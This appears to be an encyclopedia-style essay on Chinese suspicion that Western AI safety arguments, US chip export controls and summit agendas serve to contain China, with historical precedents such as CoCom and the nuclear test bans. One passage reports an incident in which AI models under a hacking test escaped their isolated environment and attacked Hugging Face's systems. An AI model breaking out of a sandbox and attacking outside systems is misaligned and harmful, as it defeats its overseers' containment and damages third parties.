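# Chinese suspicion that Western AI safety arguments serve to contain China

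## What the containment reading claims and who voices it

The containment reading is the view that Western AI safety arguments, US export controls or the agendas of international AI summits serve to hold back China's development. Chinese officials, scholars, journalists and engineers have voiced versions of it that vary widely in strength. Some accuse Western companies and governments of making up the dangers, while others accept that the dangers are real but object to the timing. The dispute matters in practice because the United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If only one of them accepted a limit, the other would be free to continue.

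Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Export controls are government rules that ban sales of goods, software or services abroad or require a licence for them. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China. Pacing means slowing or limiting the advance of frontier AI, by agreement or by rule.

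### The Qiushi essay of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi ("Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay combines a warning about AI with a complaint about other countries. Its first part lists cross-border dangers: forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan finds it "more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival.

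Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The post adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of progress rather than the Western idea of runaway self-improvement. The surrounding text favours the stronger sense, since Qing Yuan also writes that advanced AI agents continuously evolve themselves and that existing tests can hardly predict their limits.

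In the second part of the essay, Qing Yuan complains that "individual countries" practise pan-securitisation, the Chinese term for stretching "national security" to cover ordinary trade and technology. Qing Yuan says these countries repeatedly impose unilateral export controls and split up the global AI supply chain. They are also said to bypass the United Nations by forming club-like groups, where they impose a single set of values and shut out the demands of poorer countries. Qing Yuan doesn't name the countries, but the mention of repeated export controls clearly points to the United States. Qing Yuan also argues that this conduct erodes trust between major powers, and so blocks work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

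Qing Yuan's grievance depends on the danger being real, because one of the harms Qing Yuan lists is that governments cannot assess the risks together. Qing Yuan does not call the danger a fiction anywhere in this argument.

Qing Yuan cautiously advises that, with rival camps in place and full consensus out of reach for now, countries should begin where little is at stake politically: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services. These small projects would build trust for harder ones. Qing Yuan also demands red lines and AI that stays under human control, but wants room for industry to experiment and does not call for a slowdown. Oddly, the first joint projects proposed would do nothing directly about the gravest risk the essay describes.

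Eleven days later the journal's website republished the first part as a separate article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), with the sentence on human survival intact and a link to the full essay. The article omitted the passage on export controls and clubs, which was in the second part. The editors reprinted a whole part and did not pick out the warning, so the selection has limited significance, but they could have softened the sentence and did not.

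### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually separate AI safety (the system does no harm) from security (no enemy harms the system or uses it to do harm). Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Qing Yuan uses it for the threat to human survival, and it is also part of the Chinese term for pan-securitisation. A Chinese reader therefore sees the same noun in American "AI safety" and "national security", which makes it easier to suspect that one is a cover for the other.

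Westerners can misread the word too, when they count Chinese statements about AI *anquan* as agreement with their own fears. Lee (2026) gives an example in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for a US think tank concerned with technological competition. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. Chen began with threats to political security: hostile forces using synthetic video and automated accounts to stir up division, or a convincing fake of a senior leader setting off unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology. Lee argues that the main Chinese debate is between control and speed, while the American one is between safety and speed, and that the Chinese community working on frontier risk has much less institutional power than the security and industrial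 ministries.

That community's concerns have nonetheless been moving into official documents for some time. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, already found safety higher on Beijing's list of priorities, though still bound up with geopolitical competition. By September 2026 policymakers were preparing for some of the same loss-of-control risks that researchers at the US company Anthropic had described, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported. A government safety framework from the same period includes a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

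Much Chinese scepticism about AI safety is unrelated to containment. Lily Kuo reports in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that the doomsday warnings feel remote and Western to many people in China. She imagines Beijing responding to a rogue system by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. Someone who thinks this way finds the warnings overwrought. To hold the containment reading, they would also have to believe that the warnings, or the measures that follow from them, serve to hold China back.

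### Three versions of the claim

The most severe version, the pretext claim, is that Western actors invent or inflate the dangers of AI to justify restraining China. Supporting it requires evidence about both the dangers and the motives of those who warn of them. Internal papers in which company leaders or officials admitted to disbelieving their own warnings would be strong evidence. A habit of demanding limits on Chinese laboratories while exempting American ones would be weaker evidence. Warnings that lose the speaker money or damage their reputation are evidence against the claim, as are dangers that Chinese scientists find for themselves. Someone who believes the dangers are invented cannot consistently fear a catastrophe from AI, but someone who believes they are only inflated can still accept some risk, perhaps a good deal of it.

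China's government and state media have come close to this version. Lee reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". The ministry alleged exaggeration without giving a motive, while state media implied that the motive was containment.

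An incident in July 2026 counts against the claim that the dangers are invented. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI then took responsibility. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to leave the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, as the Chinese technology site DoNews recounted in *AI越狱、硅谷慌了，人类到底在害怕什么？* (2026) ("AI breaks out and Silicon Valley panics: what are humans afraid of?"). OpenAI had little to gain by admitting this. But one incident does not prove that extinction is likely, so critics can still argue that the dangers are exaggerated.

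The US president does not act as if he needs the pretext, either. In September 2026 Donald Trump blamed talk of AI danger on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). On the same trip he said of the American lead over China, "I want to keep it that way". The second remark is very direct evidence of a motive to keep the lead, but a government inventing fears about AI to restrain China would be unlikely to have its president dismiss them. The companies are separate actors, so a charge against them needs its own proof.

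The biased-remedy claim is that the dangers are real but the proposed remedies favour the United States. Qing Yuan's essay comes closest to this claim, which is also much easier to test because most of the evidence is in public texts. One can check who drafted a rule, who may inspect whom, which side must give up something it now does, and whether American laboratories face the same limits as Chinese ones. The claim does not require bad faith, since negotiators who sincerely fear a danger can still produce a lopsided rule by protecting their own country's interests. Someone who believes in catastrophic risk can also hold this claim, and has more reason to be angry, because a rule that China cannot accept will not reduce the risk.

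The frozen-lead claim is that a slowdown now would fix the present US lead in place, whatever anyone intends. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews with specialists, describes China as significantly behind in compute and data centre construction, so there is a lead to freeze. Whether a slowdown would freeze it depends on the design. If every laboratory halts at once, the gap stays as it was. If all of them may advance to a common ceiling, those behind can catch up. If only the leaders slow down, the gap shrinks. It would shrink faster still if Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics is right, in Thompson's collection, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American safety work.

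The claim that Western AI safety arguments serve to contain China is true of only some proposals. Trump has made the opposite complaint, that constraints on AI would benefit only China. The two complaints cannot both be true of the same proposal, so there is good reason to check its details before accepting either.

A person can be terrified of losing control of AI and still believe that a pause would lock in the US lead, and may therefore refuse to stop while in second place. It is hard to find a senior Chinese official who makes this argument explicitly. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, comes close in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". But Su is an outside observer describing Beijing's position, and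 the objection he describes is at least as much to US firms shaping the pause as to the size of the US lead.

### How much authority each voice carries

In late 2016 The Guardian reported that Chinese state media had said China should plan to take Taiwan by force. Its source was an editorial in the Global Times, a combative mass-market newspaper. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) uses the case to show how often foreign journalists mistake the loudest Chinese source for the most authoritative. The guide draws on the work of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, who holds that the weight of a comment depends on the rank of the body that issues it. The guide is nearly ten years old, but institutional rank changes slowly.

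Speeches by top leaders and statements by ministry spokespeople carry the most authority, but on AI they differ in emphasis. Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that countries should strengthen their awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. In Washington that September, he said AI must stay under human control. The foreign ministry made its "fearmongering" remark the same month. The two positions are consistent if Beijing accepts that there is a risk but rejects an American executive's view of what to do about it.

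An editorial in People's Daily also carries great weight, because the newspaper belongs to the Central Committee and an editorial represents the whole paper. Commentaries under pen names that sound like an institution or a role rank lower. Huan Yu Ping (2026), a People's Daily byline that sounds like the Chinese for "world commentary", urged countries in July to drop zero-sum thinking in AI governance. Specialists disagree about how high to rank such pieces. Michael Swaine, the China scholar who published Miller's scheme, at first treated them as partly authoritative but later ranked them among the more important non-authoritative sources.

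Qiushi ranks near People's Daily as an institution. It is the Central Committee's organ, Party officials organise its circulation as a political task, and its articles go through five reviews in seven stages, according to State Media Monitor's *Qiushi* (2026). Its editors would therefore have published a sentence about threats to human survival deliberately. Yet Qing Yuan's name appears without a post or an institution, and under Miller's rule an individual's article carries less weight than one that a committee has produced or approved. The safest reading is that the Party's editors consider the warning acceptable to publish, but that it doesn't commit any ministry to anything.

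Miller does not consider the Global Times authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial publication and does not speak for its parent, People's Daily. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* notes that the newspaper supports itself financially, but adds that the propaganda system has also used it to send deliberately vague signals. A fierce Global Times editorial on American AI policy might therefore be a trial balloon or an attempt to attract readers, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

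State-linked scholars have expertise and access but cannot commit the state. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University discussed AI risk and China's responsibilities in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went further in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a People's Daily commentator. Zeng thinks it is better to slow down a little and lay a foundation for safety, and holds that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. The second view partly answers the frozen-lead claim because it puts the heavier burden on whoever is ahead.

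Commercial technology media write for readers and advertisers, and their coverage shows what interests a technically minded public. When more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a petition on pacing in the summer of 2026, DoNews explained that they wanted the ability to brake AI development rather than an immediate stop. Its columnist found countermeasures against runaway AI entirely reasonable.

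Individual engineers who post online speak only for themselves, but their posts are worth reading because a slowdown would need their cooperation and because the laboratories' ambitions affect how they would respond to one. Leaks can reveal more than posts. Thompson notes that a transcript from a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, is devoted to building AI that matches human experts across fields. Nobody at that meeting was speaking to satisfy a censor, though a founder has other reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors.

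### What censorship does and does not let an observer infer

Chinese authorities control what the press may print, so a published article shows first of all that they allowed it. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, told The China Project that quick, non-authoritative commentary can reveal domestic pressure on the government, but that the government is allowing that pressure to exist. Such commentary also shows the limits of acceptable debate, and a later deletion shows that an author crossed them. Weiss recommends looking at the whole run of coverage, because it gives a better idea than any single angry article of what the authorities want the public to notice.

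An official newspaper printed an interview in which Zeng Yi, a government scientist, made a case for slowing down. The newspaper would have been unlikely to do so if the containment reading were compulsory. The interview cannot show how many Chinese scientists agree with Zeng, or whether any leader does.

Silence is harder to interpret, because an engineer who thinks the containment reading is nonsense may see no advantage in defending an American company in public, and one who believes the pretext claim may keep quiet while Xi is preparing to meet Trump. Shortly before Trump's first inauguration in 2017, a leaked order reportedly told Chinese outlets to use only reports from the state news agency Xinhua on relations with the United States, and banned unauthorised criticism of Trump. Outsiders can rarely authenticate such orders, but they can reasonably suspect one when many newspapers switch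 to identical Xinhua reports at once. In that case, the number of articles is not a reliable measure of opinion.

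## Earlier technology embargoes and arms treaties as Chinese precedents

Western governments withheld technology from China, and asked it to limit its weapons, for decades before anyone proposed slowing down AI. Chinese readers who are told that a new limit is for everyone's safety can compare it with those earlier cases. The stated reason was sincere in some of them and mistaken in at least one, and sometimes the danger was real but the limit also favored the West.

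### CoCom and the China differential

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep weapons and militarily useful civilian goods out of the Soviet bloc. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War, CoCom's members added a China Committee, ChinCom, with a stricter list. The gap between the two lists, which officials called the "China differential", meant that a British firm could sell some goods to Moscow but not to Shanghai.

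American officials justified the restrictions by citing "Chinese aggression in Korea", a phrase quoted in ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. China was then fighting American and allied troops, and few governments sell strategic goods to an army they are fighting. The war explains less of the later policy, because the fighting stopped in 1953 but the stricter list lasted until 1957, and the United States kept its own, nearly total embargo until 1971. Huang's *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s* reports that many American business people asked for a review once the allies had relaxed their rules, but lost to hostile officials and the China lobby. They didn't push very hard, since the Chinese market offered them little.

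Time's *Cutting the List* reported foreign traders' complaint that the embargo had not noticeably stunted Soviet industry and was making China increasingly dependent on the Soviet Union. ChinaTalk, however, judges CoCom a success over its whole life. Both may be right, if decades of controls slowed Soviet technology while the China list pushed Beijing towards Moscow.

Chinese leaders concluded that they had to make strategic goods at home. They drew the same conclusion from the conduct of their main ally, the Soviet Union, which in 1959 broke its 1957 promise to help China build an atomic bomb.

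In the 1980s CoCom's members loosened their export controls on China, which had become a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union, although the Communist Party was still in power. A reader in Beijing can reasonably infer that the controls depended more on whether Washington needed China than on how China governed itself. The episode is also evidence that the West has not always wanted to keep China backward.

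### Sanctions after 1989, the Yinhe and the Wolf Amendment

After soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States stopped arms sales to China. Congress then restricted exports of munitions, police equipment and satellites and suspended nuclear cooperation, though it let the president grant exceptions. The European Community also stopped its arms trade with China. Both the United States and the Community cited the killings, and China's government called the sanctions interference in its internal affairs. A Chinese critic can fairly point to how long the sanctions have lasted, since the arms bans are still in force.

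In the summer of 1993 the US government accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe ("Milky Way"), of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the two governments argued, until Saudi officials, with American experts present, searched it in the port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. The US government refused to apologise. Chinese retellings often add that the Americans cut off the ship's satellite navigation, which is hard to confirm, and give this as a reason why China built its own system, BeiDou.

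Of these cases, the Yinhe incident gives the best grounds for distrusting American warnings that outsiders cannot check. It is evidence of bad intelligence, not of a made-up danger. But a Chinese official who hears that secret tests have found a Chinese AI model dangerous might well remember the Yinhe and ask to see the tests.

The Wolf Amendment of 2011 forbids the US space agency NASA to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China without special authorisation. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, cited espionage and human rights. China, which had no part in the International Space Station, built its own station, Tiangong, and finished assembling it in 2022. Chinese commentators often cite Tiangong as proof that exclusion fails. It proves that China could build a station alone, but nobody knows how much sooner China would have done so with help.

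CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) among some forty countries. Russia belongs to it and India joined in 2017, but China is not a member. Each member decides which exports to license, so China's absence does not in itself bar it from buying anything. But the members write the common control lists without China, the kind of unfairness the biased-remedy claim describes. Xi Jinping drew the general lesson in 2018, when he told scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging.

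### The treaty that China called a fraud

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The Partial Test Ban Treaty responded to a well-founded fear, because fallout from atmospheric tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth. China was then less than fifteen months from its first nuclear explosion.

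Three days before negotiators finished the treaty, China's official news agency accused the United States of trying to stop China becoming a nuclear power, according to N.Z. Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*. When China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, the Chinese Government (1964) said it had long ago called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It also accused the three powers of trying to consolidate a nuclear monopoly and tie the hands of peace-loving countries. China directed much of its anger at Moscow, and Time's *The Nonsigners* described a Chinese broadcast alleging that Soviet leaders wanted to compromise with the Americans to keep the monopoly.

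The accusation had some basis. The United States and the Soviet Union had each tested hundreds of times and could continue testing underground, while a new nuclear state would have had to start with underground testing, which was harder. China did not manage an underground test until 1969. President Kennedy also told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Because the fallout was also real, the episode fits the biased-remedy claim much better than the pretext claim.

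China, which was preparing its own bomb, responded to the treaty with a much broader proposal. On 31 July 1963 it called on every country to renounce and destroy all nuclear weapons and proposed a world summit to discuss this, according to the *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The first steps included ending all tests, even the underground ones the treaty allowed. They also included dismantling all foreign military bases, which the United States was never going to accept.

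China's distrust of the treaty extended to other offers. In June 1966 the People's Daily disclosed that an American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual promise, linked to the test ban, not to use nuclear weapons first. China had already promised never to use them first, but the newspaper called the American proposal "a fraud" to lure China into the treaty, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*.

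### The non-proliferation bargain and why a freeze looks like a ranking

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on an exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let international inspectors verify this. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to sharing equipment and knowledge for it. The countries with weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A country counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

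China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, early enough for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to recognise it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. It still refused to join and denounced the treaty as a scheme by the United States and the Soviet Union. It acceded in 1992 as one of the five. A Chinese writer who calls the treaty unfair to latecomers is therefore objecting to a rule that favours China.

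The disarmament side of the bargain is faring poorly. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without consensus and that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired that February with no successor. A country without nuclear weapons can see that its own promise still binds it while the nuclear-armed states have neglected theirs. China shares the blame, because American worry about its nuclear build-up was, according to Perry World House, among the main obstacles to extending New START.

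The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 banned all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. By then the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and China forty-five. The ban applied equally to both countries, but American designers could keep refining their computer simulations with data from their past tests, while Chinese designers had far less data. An equal limit preserves the lead of whichever country is already ahead, so a late developer sees a proposal that everyone stop as a demand that it stay behind.

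The frozen-lead claim applies this reasoning to AI, and some American supporters of pacing accept the point. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

Yet China signed the test ban on the day it opened. It had hurried through a last series of tests, ending at Lop Nor on 29 July 1996, and suspended testing the next day. Its official statement said that China had established a "streamlined and effective nuclear self-defence force", in the words of Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*. China could accept a ban that locked in its inferior position because it could already deter an attack, which did not take a thousand tests. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

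By 1996 other countries were making China's old complaint. Hinman reported in *Call for nuclear test ban treaty* that India objected to the United States, France and Britain pressing developing countries to sign the treaty while refusing to set a timetable for destroying their own stockpiles. India did not sign, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Whether AI has an equivalent of "enough" is an open question. If China could protect itself with models somewhat behind the best, it might accept a limit as it accepted the test ban. If the leader's advantage keeps growing, China will never feel safe in second place, and the nuclear precedent suggests that it would try to catch up before signing an agreement.

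### Climate policy as the counter-example

China was also suspicious of limits on carbon emissions and resisted outside pressure, but in this case its government came to believe in the problem. Chan (2026) traces the change in *How China became climate-pilled* ("pilled" is internet slang for convinced). In the 1980s and 1990s the government's main worry was finding enough power for China's factories. Peak demand frequently exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent, and rolling blackouts were common. China was a founding member of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, but it fought binding commitments, arguing that industrialised countries had caused most of the emissions. As late as 2007 President Hu Jintao argued that developed countries should cut first and help the others, whose first priority was growth and better living standards.

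Unofficially, some commentators went further and wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy" (低碳阴谋), in which the West was deliberately using climate change to slow China's development. Chan considers this view prominent but far from mainstream. Those who call AI safety a pretext for containing China make the same argument.

Chan places the turning point in the late 2000s. In 2006, after four years of study, twelve government agencies reported that worsening droughts and other effects of climate change were already threatening China's food supplies and fragile ecosystems. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its 12th Five-Year Plan, and the conspiracy talk stopped. Chan believes Chinese leaders had by then taken on the problem as their own. He wants them to treat AI risk the same way, as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, and thinks they can do so without believing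 that superintelligence is imminent.

The agencies' report came out a year before Hu's speech, so Chinese science did not by itself persuade China to accept limits. By 2011 China also stood to gain an industry. Chan insists that the conviction is genuine, because a government that cared only about energy security would not work so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. Eco-Business' *How climate became China's strategy for survival and security* puts more weight on self-reliance, and it shows how large the industrial gain was, with China now making 70 per cent of electric vehicles and at least 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The conspiracy talk may also have ended because the authorities censored it, a possibility Chan himself mentions.

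The terms on offer also made climate limits easier for China to accept. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions cuts only for industrialised countries. In 2009 China made its own pledge to emit less carbon per unit of economic output, which still allowed its total emissions to rise. China's acceptance of a limit that left plenty of room to grow is little evidence of whether it would accept a halt.

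AI safety differs from climate policy first in its commercial incentives. Solar panels cut emissions and earn revenue, whereas limits on frontier AI restrain a product that China hopes to profit from. Safety testing may become a business, but it is unlikely to be as large as the electric car industry. Chinese officials could also measure droughts in their own provinces, while nobody has yet experienced a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Finally, the governments that asked China to cut emissions did not refuse to sell it wind turbines, but since 2022 the United States has both warned about AI and withheld chips.

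Time is another difficulty, because frontier AI changes within months, whereas more than two decades passed between the founding of the climate panel and the 12th Five-Year Plan.

Climate policy did not make the United States and China friends either. Breakthrough Institute's *Six Things the Climate Movement Gets Wrong About China* calls the idea that climate partnership could defuse their rivalry a fantasy. This does little to weaken Chan's argument, which depends on China acting on its own assessment rather than on trust in Washington.

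### What Chinese writers on AI cite

Chinese commentary on AI often invokes the Cold War, but pieces that name specific technology embargoes or arms treaties are much harder to find. One exception is *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), a 2025 article by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Su and Jia warn that comparing AI with nuclear technology easily reminds people of the limits that the Non-Proliferation Treaty set on nuclear tests by latecomers, which gives countries a stronger motive to race ahead while the rules are still immature. This description of the treaty is slightly inaccurate, because it bars newcomers from having nuclear weapons at all, and the limits on testing come mainly from the test bans.

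Su and Jia also see a Cold War strategy in the January 2025 US framework for controlling the spread of AI chips and models, which they describe as an attempt to isolate rivals by dividing countries into camps. But their case against the nuclear model is mostly technical. A bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium and large plants that inspectors can watch, while AI spreads through open code and has uses that nobody can list in advance. They add that people choose historical analogies sometimes out of conviction and sometimes to suit their policy, and they accuse American hawks of the second.

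The nuclear analogy came largely from Western advocates of regulation. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that three founders of OpenAI proposed a body for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Many Western specialists also dislike the comparison. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, say it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A Chinese scholar may therefore reject the nuclear model without believing that Western AI safety arguments serve to contain China.

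In July 2026, the Global Times commentary *"核能"还是"核武"？* ("Nuclear energy or nuclear weapons?") borrowed a metaphor from a New York Times opinion piece, in which Americans treat AI as a nuclear weapon and the Chinese treat it as nuclear energy. The newspaper objected that the weapon metaphor assumes only a monopoly can bring safety. It preferred to manage AI the way countries manage nuclear power, through international standards, shared technology and supervision. This resembles the peaceful-use provisions of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the commentary does not mention the treaty.

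Other Chinese authors use the Cold War as a general label. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) applies it to a US government demand that Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two advanced models. Li Yan, who directs an institute at a state think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, accuses some countries of using Cold War logic to entrench their technological dominance in *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* ("Why cling to old rivalries in a new intelligent era?", 2026). But the history Li recalls is one of cooperation, including visits to China in the 1970s by the American AI pioneer Herbert Simon.

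When these writers do name a precedent, it is often recent. The state broadcaster's *美国筑起AI墙* (CCTV News, 2026) ("America builds an AI wall") calls US restrictions on Chinese AI an old tactic, previously used against Chinese electric cars and solar panels. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), begins her account with the first Trump administration and its blacklisting of the telecoms company Huawei.

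Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2023) wrote about arms control without resentment in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("International security challenges and governance of AI"), listing its lessons among several ways to govern military AI. Zhu was more suspicious of new rules than of old treaties. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends in global AI security governance"), Zhu and Su Shi (2023) accused the United States and Europe of using "soft rules" on military AI to gain an advantage.

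Western analysts draw the explicit comparison with CoCom more readily. ChinaTalk looks to it for lessons about competing with China, and Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* treats it as a case study. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* revisits the China differential to discuss what he calls a return to "economic containment". When Americans study CoCom in order to copy it, they give Chinese critics better evidence of an intent to contain China than the embargo of the 1950s does.

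The older cases have not necessarily faded from Chinese memory. Chinese writing about chips mentions CoCom, by the nickname Batong (巴统), and readers can supply history that an author leaves out. But explaining today's suspicion mainly by the embargoes of the 1950s goes beyond what these authors wrote, and Huawei comes to mind sooner.

### How far the precedents carry

The precedents are much more relevant to export controls than to warnings about AI. Governments imposed the embargoes and negotiated the treaties, while many of the people who warn about loss of control are researchers with no power over trade. A long record of technology denial makes it more likely that the next US export rule aims partly to preserve an American lead, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an AI system can escape human control.

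A list of embargoes also leaves out cooperation between the United States and China. The two countries signed an agreement on science and technology in 1979, and Chinese rockets launched American satellites in the 1990s. A prediction of American behaviour based on the past would have to take these into account as well.

The claim that restrictions hold China back is also in some tension with the claim that they make it stronger. Pearls and Irritations' *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us* argues that technology bans rarely slow China down and often speed it up. CCTV also maintains that American barriers cannot stop Chinese AI. If so, the controls may still be an attempt at containment, but an ineffective one. Cai is more cautious, expecting higher costs at first and perhaps a leap in capability after a long process, and she warns that a weak response could entrench the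 gap.

China now controls its own AI exports, which makes it harder to treat every restriction as containment. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed to ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26, across AI, biomedicine and solar power. Rong Zhihui (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* ("No escape now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world") that the restrictions would cover a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten. Technology already in the public domain, including open-source models, would be exempt. A commerce ministry spokesperson said China was following common international practice and guarding against risks, which is roughly how American officials defend their own controls.

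## US chip controls and the dispute over distillation

American officials have justified controls on AI chips mainly by citing China's military, and sometimes by citing the US lead in technology. Only one of the main rules relied on the dangers of AI itself, and the government dropped it before companies had to comply. The controls are therefore good evidence that the United States wants to hold China back in some respects, but much weaker evidence that it uses AI safety as an excuse.

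### Two officials on slowing China down

In September 2021 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States needed to work with Europe if it really wanted to "slow down China's rate of innovation", NBC Chicago reported. That week Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that the remark revealed America's real intention to contain and suppress China's development.

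Chinese critics have good reason to remember the remark, because Raimondo's department later issued the chip rules. But she made it a year before the first of those rules, and she was talking about innovation in general, not warning about AI. Her words support the view that export controls serve to contain China, but not the claim that AI safety is a pretext for containment, because she spoke openly about slowing China down.

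President Biden's national security adviser was more explicit a year later. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most for economic growth and military modernisation in the coming decade. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

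Sullivan made the remark while discussing export controls, which can widen a country's lead only by slowing the other side down. It is the best single piece of evidence that the policy targets China's technological progress as well as particular weapons. It also makes the biased-remedy claim more plausible, because a government that wants the largest possible lead is unlikely to draft a neutral limit on AI, and it gives people who hold the frozen-lead claim a reason to fear that Washington would welcome the freeze. But Sullivan did not justify the lead by saying that AI might escape human control, so the speech is not evidence that American officials invented that danger.

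In an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022), an Oxford graduate, linked the speech to an "ideological Cold War mentality" in US strategy. CGTN added that the views were his own.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers US export controls on civilian and dual-use goods. It lists the technical features that bring a product under control, requires exporters to apply for a licence, and announces how it will judge applications. In October 2022 it announced a "presumption of denial" for advanced AI chips bound for China, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal.

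The 2022 rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. The processing score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but fell outside the rule because its connection was slower.

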